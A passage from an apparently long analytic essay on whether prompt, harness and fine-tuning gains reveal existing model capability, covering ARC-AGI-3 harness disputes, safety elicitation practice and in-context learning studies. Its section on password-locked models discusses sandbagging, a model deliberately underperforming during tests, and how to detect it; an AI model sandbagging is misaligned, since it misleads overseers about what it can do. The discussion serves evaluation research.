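Memory accounts for 80 points of GPT-4o's 89-point gain on the Game of 24, but for much less of the gain on some other tasks. On equation balancing, where the model has to fill in missing operators, GPT-4o gained 38 of its 50 points from the instructions alone. Claude did more than double its score on the AIME maths exam, which is the paper's headline result, but half of that gain came without memory, and the remaining 13.3 points amount to four questions out of 30.

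GPT-4o's 99% depended on an idea for the program that came from its own weights, a harness that kept the program from one puzzle to the next, and a Python interpreter that did the searching. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o could write a solver, since nobody gave it one, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o could find the solutions through written arithmetic. A user who gave it one puzzle, with no earlier ones to learn from, should expect accuracy closer to the 19%.

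This is why every verdict in the table includes "with Python". Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture, and treat the surrounding software as background conditions. But when that software becomes very complex, they think it makes more sense to say that its builders have created a new model. An interpreter and a page of notes are fairly simple, so they could count as background conditions here, but no precise level of complexity separates background conditions from a new model.

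Claude's 14% is harder to interpret. Suzgun and colleagues take it to show that the method depends on a model's innate capacity to find reusable strategies. Yet Claude found and reused a code-based method for balancing equations, a similar problem, and reached 100%. More likely, Claude could have written a solver for the Game of 24 but kept doing the arithmetic without code, so its notes never contained a program to reuse. Instructing Claude to search with a program would test this explanation. If Claude then solved the puzzles, it would have had the capability under all four definitions even when it scored 14%.

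### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

A recent dispute about a harness raises the same issue. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, received two very different scores on the benchmark's semi-private games.

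ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses OpenAI's "compaction" to manage long conversations. The two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons.

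| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

At the same level of effort, changing the harness added 36 to 80 points. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. If the "none" setting means that Astra produced no hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, and the 61-point gain at that setting must have come from something else, perhaps the way the adapter handles the game's history.

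ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the comparable one because every company's model gets the same minimal interface, so differences between scores don't come from differences between harnesses. It says the interface contains all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to preserve in its notes. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. In its view, the Provider Adapter score measures something separate, which is how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize will report both scores from now on.

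OpenAI had already objected to this approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded all the private reasoning of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained, and when it ran the public games that way, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself and has an interest in the result, but the objection is a good one because the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had just been thinking.

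Harding and Sharadin's account supports OpenAI here. They argue that the same conditions can hold back different models by different amounts, so a fair comparison of capabilities should give each model the conditions that suit it best. For example, Jeong and colleagues found that the apparent advantage of medical models depended heavily on whose prompt the researchers used. But the argument holds only if every model in the comparison gets the conditions that suit it best.

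The most widely reported comparison used a different harness for each model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, Astra's lead shrinks from 92.1 points to 54.9.

The article's title overstates the opposite case. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar settings in OpenAI's July experiment but reached only 38.3% on the public games. Neither harness contains the rules of the games, so Astra had to discover them by playing. The adapter helped Astra keep and use what it had worked out. Under the some-prompt definition, extended to cover harnesses, Astra can play these games nearly perfectly. Its score would be 62.7% under a limited-prompt definition that excluded providers' own memory features.

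Astra also played in a third setting, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For one maze game, it built tools that included a route finder and a program for predicting patrols. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The same description would fit GPT-4o's results on the Game of 24.

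### Why safety testers use the actor definition

Safety testers try to find out what a realistic attacker could get from the whole system. If a criminal can break into a hospital's computers with a model, a good prompt and a set of hacking tools, the harm is the same whether the decisive step came from the model's weights or from the tools.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods for getting a model to show its full capability. These methods must minimise the risk of underestimating the model and match both the abilities of potential misusers and the way the developer expects people to use the model. Prompt engineering is only one of the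 code's examples, which also include extra computing time, tools, surrounding software and fine-tuning.

The UK's AI Security Institute likewise wants evaluations to reveal "the full range of what models can be used to achieve" (*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*). This is close to the actor definition because it covers what people can do with a model as well as what the model does alone. The institute's examples of elicitation range from carefully written prompts to access to outside tools.

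The choice of actor can change a result greatly. In tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, some developers report "pass@5" scores, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts at a task has about a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five.

| How the actor uses the model | Chance of success |
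|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% |
| Five attempts, keeping the majority answer | 6% |
| Five attempts, keeping any that works | 67% |

The majority figure assumes that the wrong attempts agree with one another, as they would on a yes-or-no question. The 67% applies to someone who can tell which attempt worked, such as a hacker who can run each program and see if it gets in. For someone who can't check, five attempts may be no better than one. A tester who reports only one of these figures is making an assumption about the actor, even if it is unstated.

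Generous elicitation can also overestimate danger. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, offers an example evaluation protocol that tries to avoid being overly conservative. METR gives advice on estimating capability when testers may not have elicited everything, but warns that its methods can produce an overestimate if testers wrongly treat some failures as spurious. A crash in the testing software is spurious, because a real attacker would fix it. It is much less clear whether an attacker could stop a model from giving up halfway through a long task.

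In a November 2025 framework document based partly on the European code, METR calls for state-of-the-art elicitation together with safety margins. Margins are necessary because testers have weeks to look for a good prompt, while the public may have years. *The Elicitation Game*, a study presented at a 2025 machine-learning conference, notes that people have sometimes elicited new capabilities from models long after release.

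The actor definition leaves open how much of a dangerous result comes from the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists this among the field's unsolved problems, along with how to tell a model that lacks a capability from one whose capability the tester failed to invoke. The answer affects the choice of remedy. Restricting a tool may be enough if most of the danger comes from it, but if most comes from the weights, other people can build the tool, and the developer has to consider whether to release the model.

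### Capability hidden behind a password

Testers can rarely measure how much capability they have failed to elicit, because they don't know a model's true limit. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by building models with a known limit. Newer models have long since replaced the small open models they used, but the design still shows how a highly capable model can score low.

In training, each model learned to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter coding model imitated the poor programs of a 1-billion-parameter model when the password was missing. Tests without the password would have shown weak programming ability, although the model's weights could produce much better code.

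The group then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password by fine-tuning the models further. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a whole program. Training on examples that were often wrong recovered less, no matter how many the group used. Without good examples, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance, as long as the model's early attempts were good enough and the testers could recognise the better ones.

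These results are encouraging for testers who can fine-tune a model. They may not apply to every hidden capability, because the researchers created the lock through fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning may remove that kind of lock unusually easily. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained models with the lock from the start and got broadly similar results. They warn that fine-tuning could be unreliable for a model more skilled than the people who write the examples.

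The locked models show why the actor definition has to specify the actor's access. The password is short and contains no programming knowledge, so the model has the capability under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition. They consider a capability hidden from a person who doesn't know the prompt that elicits it. Someone who can only send prompts and doesn't know the password may never get good code, but someone with a copy of the weights and a few good examples can.

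Greenblatt and colleagues were partly concerned with sandbagging, in which a system deliberately performs below its ability during a test. A large gain from a prompt isn't enough to show sandbagging. Llama-3.1-8B did much better on school maths problems when prompted to reason, and the simplest explanation is that it had sometimes answered before working out the steps. Greenblatt and colleagues cite another study in which some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated. Models could learn that pattern from human writing without aiming to hide what they can do.

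Developers train a password-locked model to imitate a weaker one, so even this model isn't choosing to withhold anything in the sense that worries safety researchers. Its scores could still look the same as those of a model that was underperforming on purpose. To support a claim of deliberate withholding, a tester would need evidence about why the score was low. One useful experiment would keep the questions and answer format the same and change only whether the prompt includes a warning that a high score will lead the developer to restrict the model. If the score fell only with the warning, a misread format or missing reasoning steps would be a poor explanation for the drop.

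## The argument that the capability was there all along, premise by premise

The elicitation reading rests on a short argument that people seldom write out in full:

1. The model's weights did not change.
2. Nothing supplied with the prompt did the task or taught the model to do it.
3. Success under those conditions exercises a capability the model already had.

If all three premises are true of a prompt gain, the model had the capability before anyone wrote the prompt. The first premise, that the weights stay the same, is true of any frozen model if both scores come from the same version. But it proves little alone, because the weights also stay the same when the prompt contains the answer key. The some-prompt definition of capability drops the second premise, so it counts a model as capable even when the prompt gives it the answers.

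### Prompt search as learning

When a program adjusts something to raise its score on labelled examples, researchers normally call that learning. A prompt optimizer does exactly this, with words in place of weights. Agrawal and colleagues describe GEPA in these terms. They treat a system's prompts and its weights as two sets of learnable parameters with a single objective:

(Π\*, Θ\*) = arg max E[μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ), m)]

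The system can be defined to include both its prompts and its weights. GEPA changes the prompts, and the reinforcement learning method GRPO changes the weights. On this view, the second premise is false for any optimized prompt, because the search for that prompt taught the system something and stored it as text.

If GRPO raised a model's score by ten points, most people would say training had improved the model. If GEPA gained the same ten points from the same scored questions, it seems arbitrary to say the model had the capability all along just because the result is a page of text.

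Chen cites an argument by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce in some of its attempts. If so, some gains from reinforcement learning also come from eliciting existing capability, even though the training changed the weights.

So what a search found matters more than whether it stored the result in text or in weights. It may have found a fact or method that the model lacked, which would contradict the second premise. Or it may have found something out about the model, such as which wording gets it to attempt the task. In that case the optimizer learned something, but nobody taught the model the task.

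Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) showed in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* how much a good prompt can depend on labelled data. Researchers often described prompting with a handful of demonstrations as few-shot learning, although they had used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. Perez and colleagues called this "tuned few-shot learning" and argued that it should be compared with ordinary supervised learning on the same total amount of data. In "true few-shot learning", the few demonstrations are the only labelled examples available, even for choosing the prompt.

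They tested the difference on LAMA, a benchmark of facts such as where Dante was born. It covers 41 relations, and they had an average of 12 candidate prompts for each, such as "The birthplace of Dante was". They gave nine models, including four sizes of GPT-3, five examples per relation. One way to choose a prompt using only five examples is cross-validation. The model sees four examples and predicts the answer to the fifth, and this is repeated until each example has been left out once.

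Prompts chosen using the five examples scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompts. Perez and colleagues identified the best prompts with held-out labels, as earlier researchers had done. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation on the five examples found the best prompt only 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. On most of the smaller models, the prompt it chose beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Luck may explain some of the 5-to-7-point gap, because Perez and colleagues seem to have picked and scored the best prompts on the same questions.

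Getting the higher score therefore requires the extra held-out labels, but those labels only identified the wording that worked best, and the facts came from the models' weights. No relation had more than 16 candidate prompts, so choosing one carries at most 4 bits (log₂ 16), far too little to encode the birthplaces of hundreds of people.

This reply is weaker for GEPA, whose long prompts can contain far more than 4 bits of information. The experimenter therefore has to examine and test each prompt.

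### Demonstrations with random labels

If demonstrations teach a model its task, putting wrong answers in them should make them useless. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* on 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice. They used six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and ran each with two methods of choosing an answer.

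Each prompt normally had 16 demonstrations. In one condition the labels were correct, and in another the group replaced every label with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative".

Random labels usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, so models kept most of the benefit of having demonstrations. When every label was wrong, the worst case was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did significantly better than with no demonstrations.

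Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered them by a further 3 to 16 points in most of the setups tested. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Demonstrations with only texts or only labels helped little or not at all. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) adds that correct examples can also lower a score if their texts are expressed differently from the test questions.

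These results strongly support the second premise for the tasks tested. A prompt with random labels can't teach a model which reviews are positive, so a model that sorts reviews well after reading such a prompt must have learned the difference in training. Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels, but did learn in a broader sense, by adapting to the kind of text, the possible labels and the format. They agree with Reynolds and McDonell that demonstrations locate a task, but they think demonstrations are the clearest way to do so, while Reynolds and McDonell thought them unnecessary.

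Some individual results differ from the averages. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Random labels are also a fairly gentle test, because with two possible labels about half will be right by chance, which leaves the model no consistent wrong rule to follow. Min and colleagues mention later work by Kim and colleagues in which systematically reversed labels substantially lowered classification scores.

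### Recognizing a task and learning a new one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, designed an experiment to separate recognizing a familiar task from learning a new one. They used three kinds of prompt:

- Gold: an ordinary prompt with correct labels.
- Random: the same prompt with random labels, so the model can recognize the task but can't learn it from the pairs.
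- Abstract: a prompt with no instruction, in which an arbitrary number, letter or symbol replaces each label.

In an abstract prompt, positive reviews might be labeled 1 and negative ones 0. The group drew a new assignment of labels for every test question, so the model could do well only by working out from the demonstrations what each label meant.

They ran these prompts on 16 classification datasets with three model families, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points after eight demonstrations, and scores stayed roughly flat as models grew or saw more demonstrations. Scores with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. Small models mostly did worse with abstract labels than with random ones, but with 32 demonstrations the largest models did much better with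 abstract labels. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 abstract-label demonstrations to match their scores with gold prompts. LLaMA also improved, but didn't reach its gold-prompt scores.

Pan and colleagues point out that most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models of at most 13 billion parameters. Larger models can evidently learn something from demonstrations, so the second premise can't depend on the claim that models never learn from them.

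However, the model had quite little to learn from the abstract prompts. Two symbols can be assigned to two labels in only two ways, so the assignment carries one bit of information. Five symbols can be assigned to five labels in 120 ways, or about 7 bits. The model also had to work out which distinction the symbols marked, but its ability to tell a positive review from a negative one still came from training. Pan and colleagues concede that models may connect the patterns in a prompt to concepts they already have, which would make this learning an advanced form of recognition.

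In an arithmetic example from *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), the model's ability to add came from its weights, while the rule to add an extra one came from the prompt. The example uses an invented operation, written (?), that adds two numbers and then adds one, so 51(?)36 is 88. With no examples, the model replied that it couldn't answer without knowing the rule. After a few examples it gave the ordinary sum, and after eight it followed the new rule.

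Newer experiments with reversed labels have produced conflicting results about how far this can go. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the following accuracy scores.

| Task | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
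| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Average of eight tasks | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.8 |

On the film reviews, a model that ignored the labels would have stayed above 90%, and one that fully adopted the reversed rule would have fallen close to zero. Llama ended up near 50%, so the labels affected it strongly without teaching it the new rule. On QQP, reversed labels raised the score by 31 points, most of what correct labels achieved. Those examples can't have taught Llama the right answers, so they must have helped in some other way, such as by making the task clearer. (Krishna Kumar's headline result, an "override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative. It counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.)

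Other researchers have found that small models can learn reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it covers learned them, including two with little more than a billion parameters. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned a reversed code for financial sentiment, but it needed substantially more examples than it needed to adopt a persona. The number of examples may explain part of the disagreement, since Krishna Kumar used no more than eight.

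In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) conclude from a mathematical model of in-context learning that demonstrations mostly identify a task. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) takes a middle position that fits most of these results. It reports that models can learn truly novel tasks from a prompt, but that examples can't overcome the lasting effect of associations from training.

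### When the examples can do the task without the model

The second premise also requires that nothing supplied with the prompt did the task. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, using the labelling of political texts, such as sorting sentences from party platforms into 49 policy categories. For each text, a program retrieved the most similar labelled examples and put them into the prompt, much as Medprompt does. They then removed the language model and gave each text the most common label among its retrieved examples.

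The F1 scores below are for Mistral-7B, an older open model, on the test data. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed and false labels lower it.

| Task | Category definitions only | With retrieved examples | Share of the gain from voting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party platforms | .404 | .551 | 75% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | .548 | .774 | 93% |

A simple vote among the neighbours' labels could therefore have produced most of the gain. But Mistral might instead have reached the same answers by understanding the texts better. To test this, Mishra and colleagues kept the retrieved texts but changed some of their labels. On the reports of violence, the score against the original labels fell from .774 to .455, even though the prompt still contained the correct definitions, so Mistral was clearly relying on the labels. Randomly chosen examples lowered the score in every comparison.

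The second premise is therefore false for much of these gains. The same check would be pointless for Medprompt, because the letter B stands for a different answer in every exam question, so a vote over the neighbours' letters would do no better than chance. Retrieved exam questions can help only through their content. In many classification tasks, however, similar texts tend to have the same label, so a gain from retrieved examples needs to be compared with a vote over the neighbours' labels before anyone credits it to the model.

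### Component skills and the skill of combining them

Suppose a student is asked how long two taps take to fill a bath together, when one alone takes six minutes and the other takes three. In a hurry, she averages the two numbers and answers four and a half minutes. When her teacher tells her to show her work, she writes that in one minute the taps fill a sixth and a third of the bath, which makes half, and answers two minutes. The teacher told her nothing about taps or fractions, so she could already solve the problem. A prompt that only tells a model to reason works in the same way.

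Another student can add fractions but doesn't know how to begin. The teacher tells him to find the share of the bath each tap fills in a minute, add the shares, and divide one by the total. His answer is also two minutes. He already had every skill the method uses, but the teacher showed him how to combine them.

A third student gets a textbook. She finds a worked example about two people painting a fence, sees that it has the same structure, and adapts it to the taps. That takes ability, but her answer doesn't show that she could have solved the problem without the book. Medprompt's retrieved questions are like the textbook's examples, except that GPT-4 had written the worked solutions itself.

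If the third premise counts component skills as enough for a capability, it applies to all three students, but it also credits people with abilities they lack. Given long enough instructions, a clerk who can only copy symbols and follow written rules could calculate the date of the next eclipse, but nobody would say he had been able to predict eclipses all along. When a prompt supplies the plan, success shows that the model has the component skills and can follow a plan. Success shows that the model could combine those skills unaided only if it had to find the combination itself.

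A hint such as "think about one minute" supplies part of a plan, so there is no sharp line between a cue and a method. But an experimenter can make the hint gradually less specific and see when the model starts to fail. If the model does nearly as well with a bare cue as with the full method, it could probably have found the method itself.

Qwen3-8B, which wrote its own GEPA prompts, is like a fourth student, who works out the method herself by studying her marked homework. She needed the marks to find it, and we would normally say that she learned it. Unlike the student, who will remember the method, a frozen model needs it in the prompt every time.

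A model may also have a general capability without having a specific one. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) showed that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can be trained to infer linear functions from examples in the prompt. Given inputs and outputs from an unseen function, say y = 3a − 2b, the trained models could predict new outputs about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for this problem. The general ability to infer linear functions was in the weights, but the model had to get the coefficients 3 and −2 from the examples in the prompt. Whether it "already had the capability" depends on whether that means inferring linear functions in general or computing this particular one.

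A prompt may also improve a model's recall of memorized text instead of the skill a benchmark is meant to measure, as may have happened with Medprompt on MedQA. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found that adding demonstrations to a prompt usually brought out more memorized training data. When the demonstrations improved a model's score, performance and memorization were very strongly correlated, though this doesn't prove that memorized text caused the gains.

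### Fine-tuning can elicit capability too

The converse of the first premise, that fine-tuning must add capability because it changes the weights, is false. In Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers.

Two further results from that work make it hard to argue that the training retaught the skills. In one, the group trained locked models on examples from only one easily distinguishable part of a task, and performance recovered on the other parts too. In the other, the group trained locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B, and they ended up better than Llama-7B, so they can't have learned the extra ability by copying its answers.

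Ordinary models provide similar evidence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that methods without human labels can match or exceed human supervision on various tasks. If nobody supplied the right answers, the training can't have worked by giving the model those answers.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model absorbs from its training data. They note that a model with a hidden capability and a model without it can have the same score before training. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), depends on how the model improves from one example to the next:

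EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ\*)

Before training on example i, the model with weights θᵢ₋₁ assigns a probability to the correct answer yᵢ for the input xᵢ. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of that probability, which in base 2 is the number of bits needed to encode the answer. A confident correct prediction takes almost no bits, and an even guess between two answers takes one. The formula adds up these losses over all n examples, then subtracts the number of bits the finished model would need for n new examples, where L(θ\*) is its average loss on test data.

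Suppose two models each start with a loss of 1 bit per answer, train on 1,000 examples and finish at 0.1 bits. One improves after ten examples, so its total loss over training is 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 9 bits. The other improves only after 500 examples, so its EDL is 550 − 100 = 450 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but it is much more plausible that the first already had the capability and needed only a little training to use it.

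A low EDL doesn't prove elicitation, because some new rules are very short. "Add the numbers, then add one" is new information, but a model that can already add needs few bits to learn it. Donoway and colleagues also show that learning the answer format produces an early improvement that is separate from acquiring the capability. They develop the measure through proofs and toy models, so further experiments are needed to show how useful it is for real models.

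Fine-tuning on thousands of examples can do more than bring out a skill the model already had. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each of their political datasets, then switched the category definitions between labels. Agreement with the original labels rose by 4.6 to 29.4 points over the untuned models. The models became reliably better at following the switched definitions in only one of six cases, by 2 points. The training seems to have taught the models how the annotators had labelled texts, or strengthened associations the models already had, without improving their ability to apply a written definition.

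### What each premise needs in a particular case

The argument can be sound for one prompt gain and unsound for another, so each premise needs its own evidence.

| Premise | What to check | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights did not change | Run both prompts on the same version of the model, close together in time | The provider updated the model between the two runs |
| Nothing supplied did the task or taught it | Read the prompt, corrupt the labels, and try the examples without the model | The gain disappears when the labels are wrong, or a simple vote reproduces it |
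| Success exercises a capability already present | Name the capability, then replace any supplied method with a bare cue and test on new questions | The model succeeds only with the full method, or only on questions it may have memorized |

No single check settles the second premise. Corrupting the labels may lower a score by confusing a model that could do the task, as Llama's results on film reviews suggest. A gain that survives corrupted labels therefore supports the premise more strongly than a lost gain counts against it. Corrupting the labels also doesn't help with a long written prompt, where the added information may be in the instructions. In that case the experimenter has to remove the suspect instructions, as in the ablation of the rubric rules in GEPA's financial-analysis prompt.

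The third premise is hardest to establish for a prompt full of advice, because a model given only a bare cue may fail by misreading the task or reaching the output limit. A fair comparison keeps the format instructions and output limit the same and removes only the method from the prompt. If the score stays high, the model didn't need to be told the method. If the score falls, the experimenter should try other cues before concluding that the model couldn't have found the method itself.
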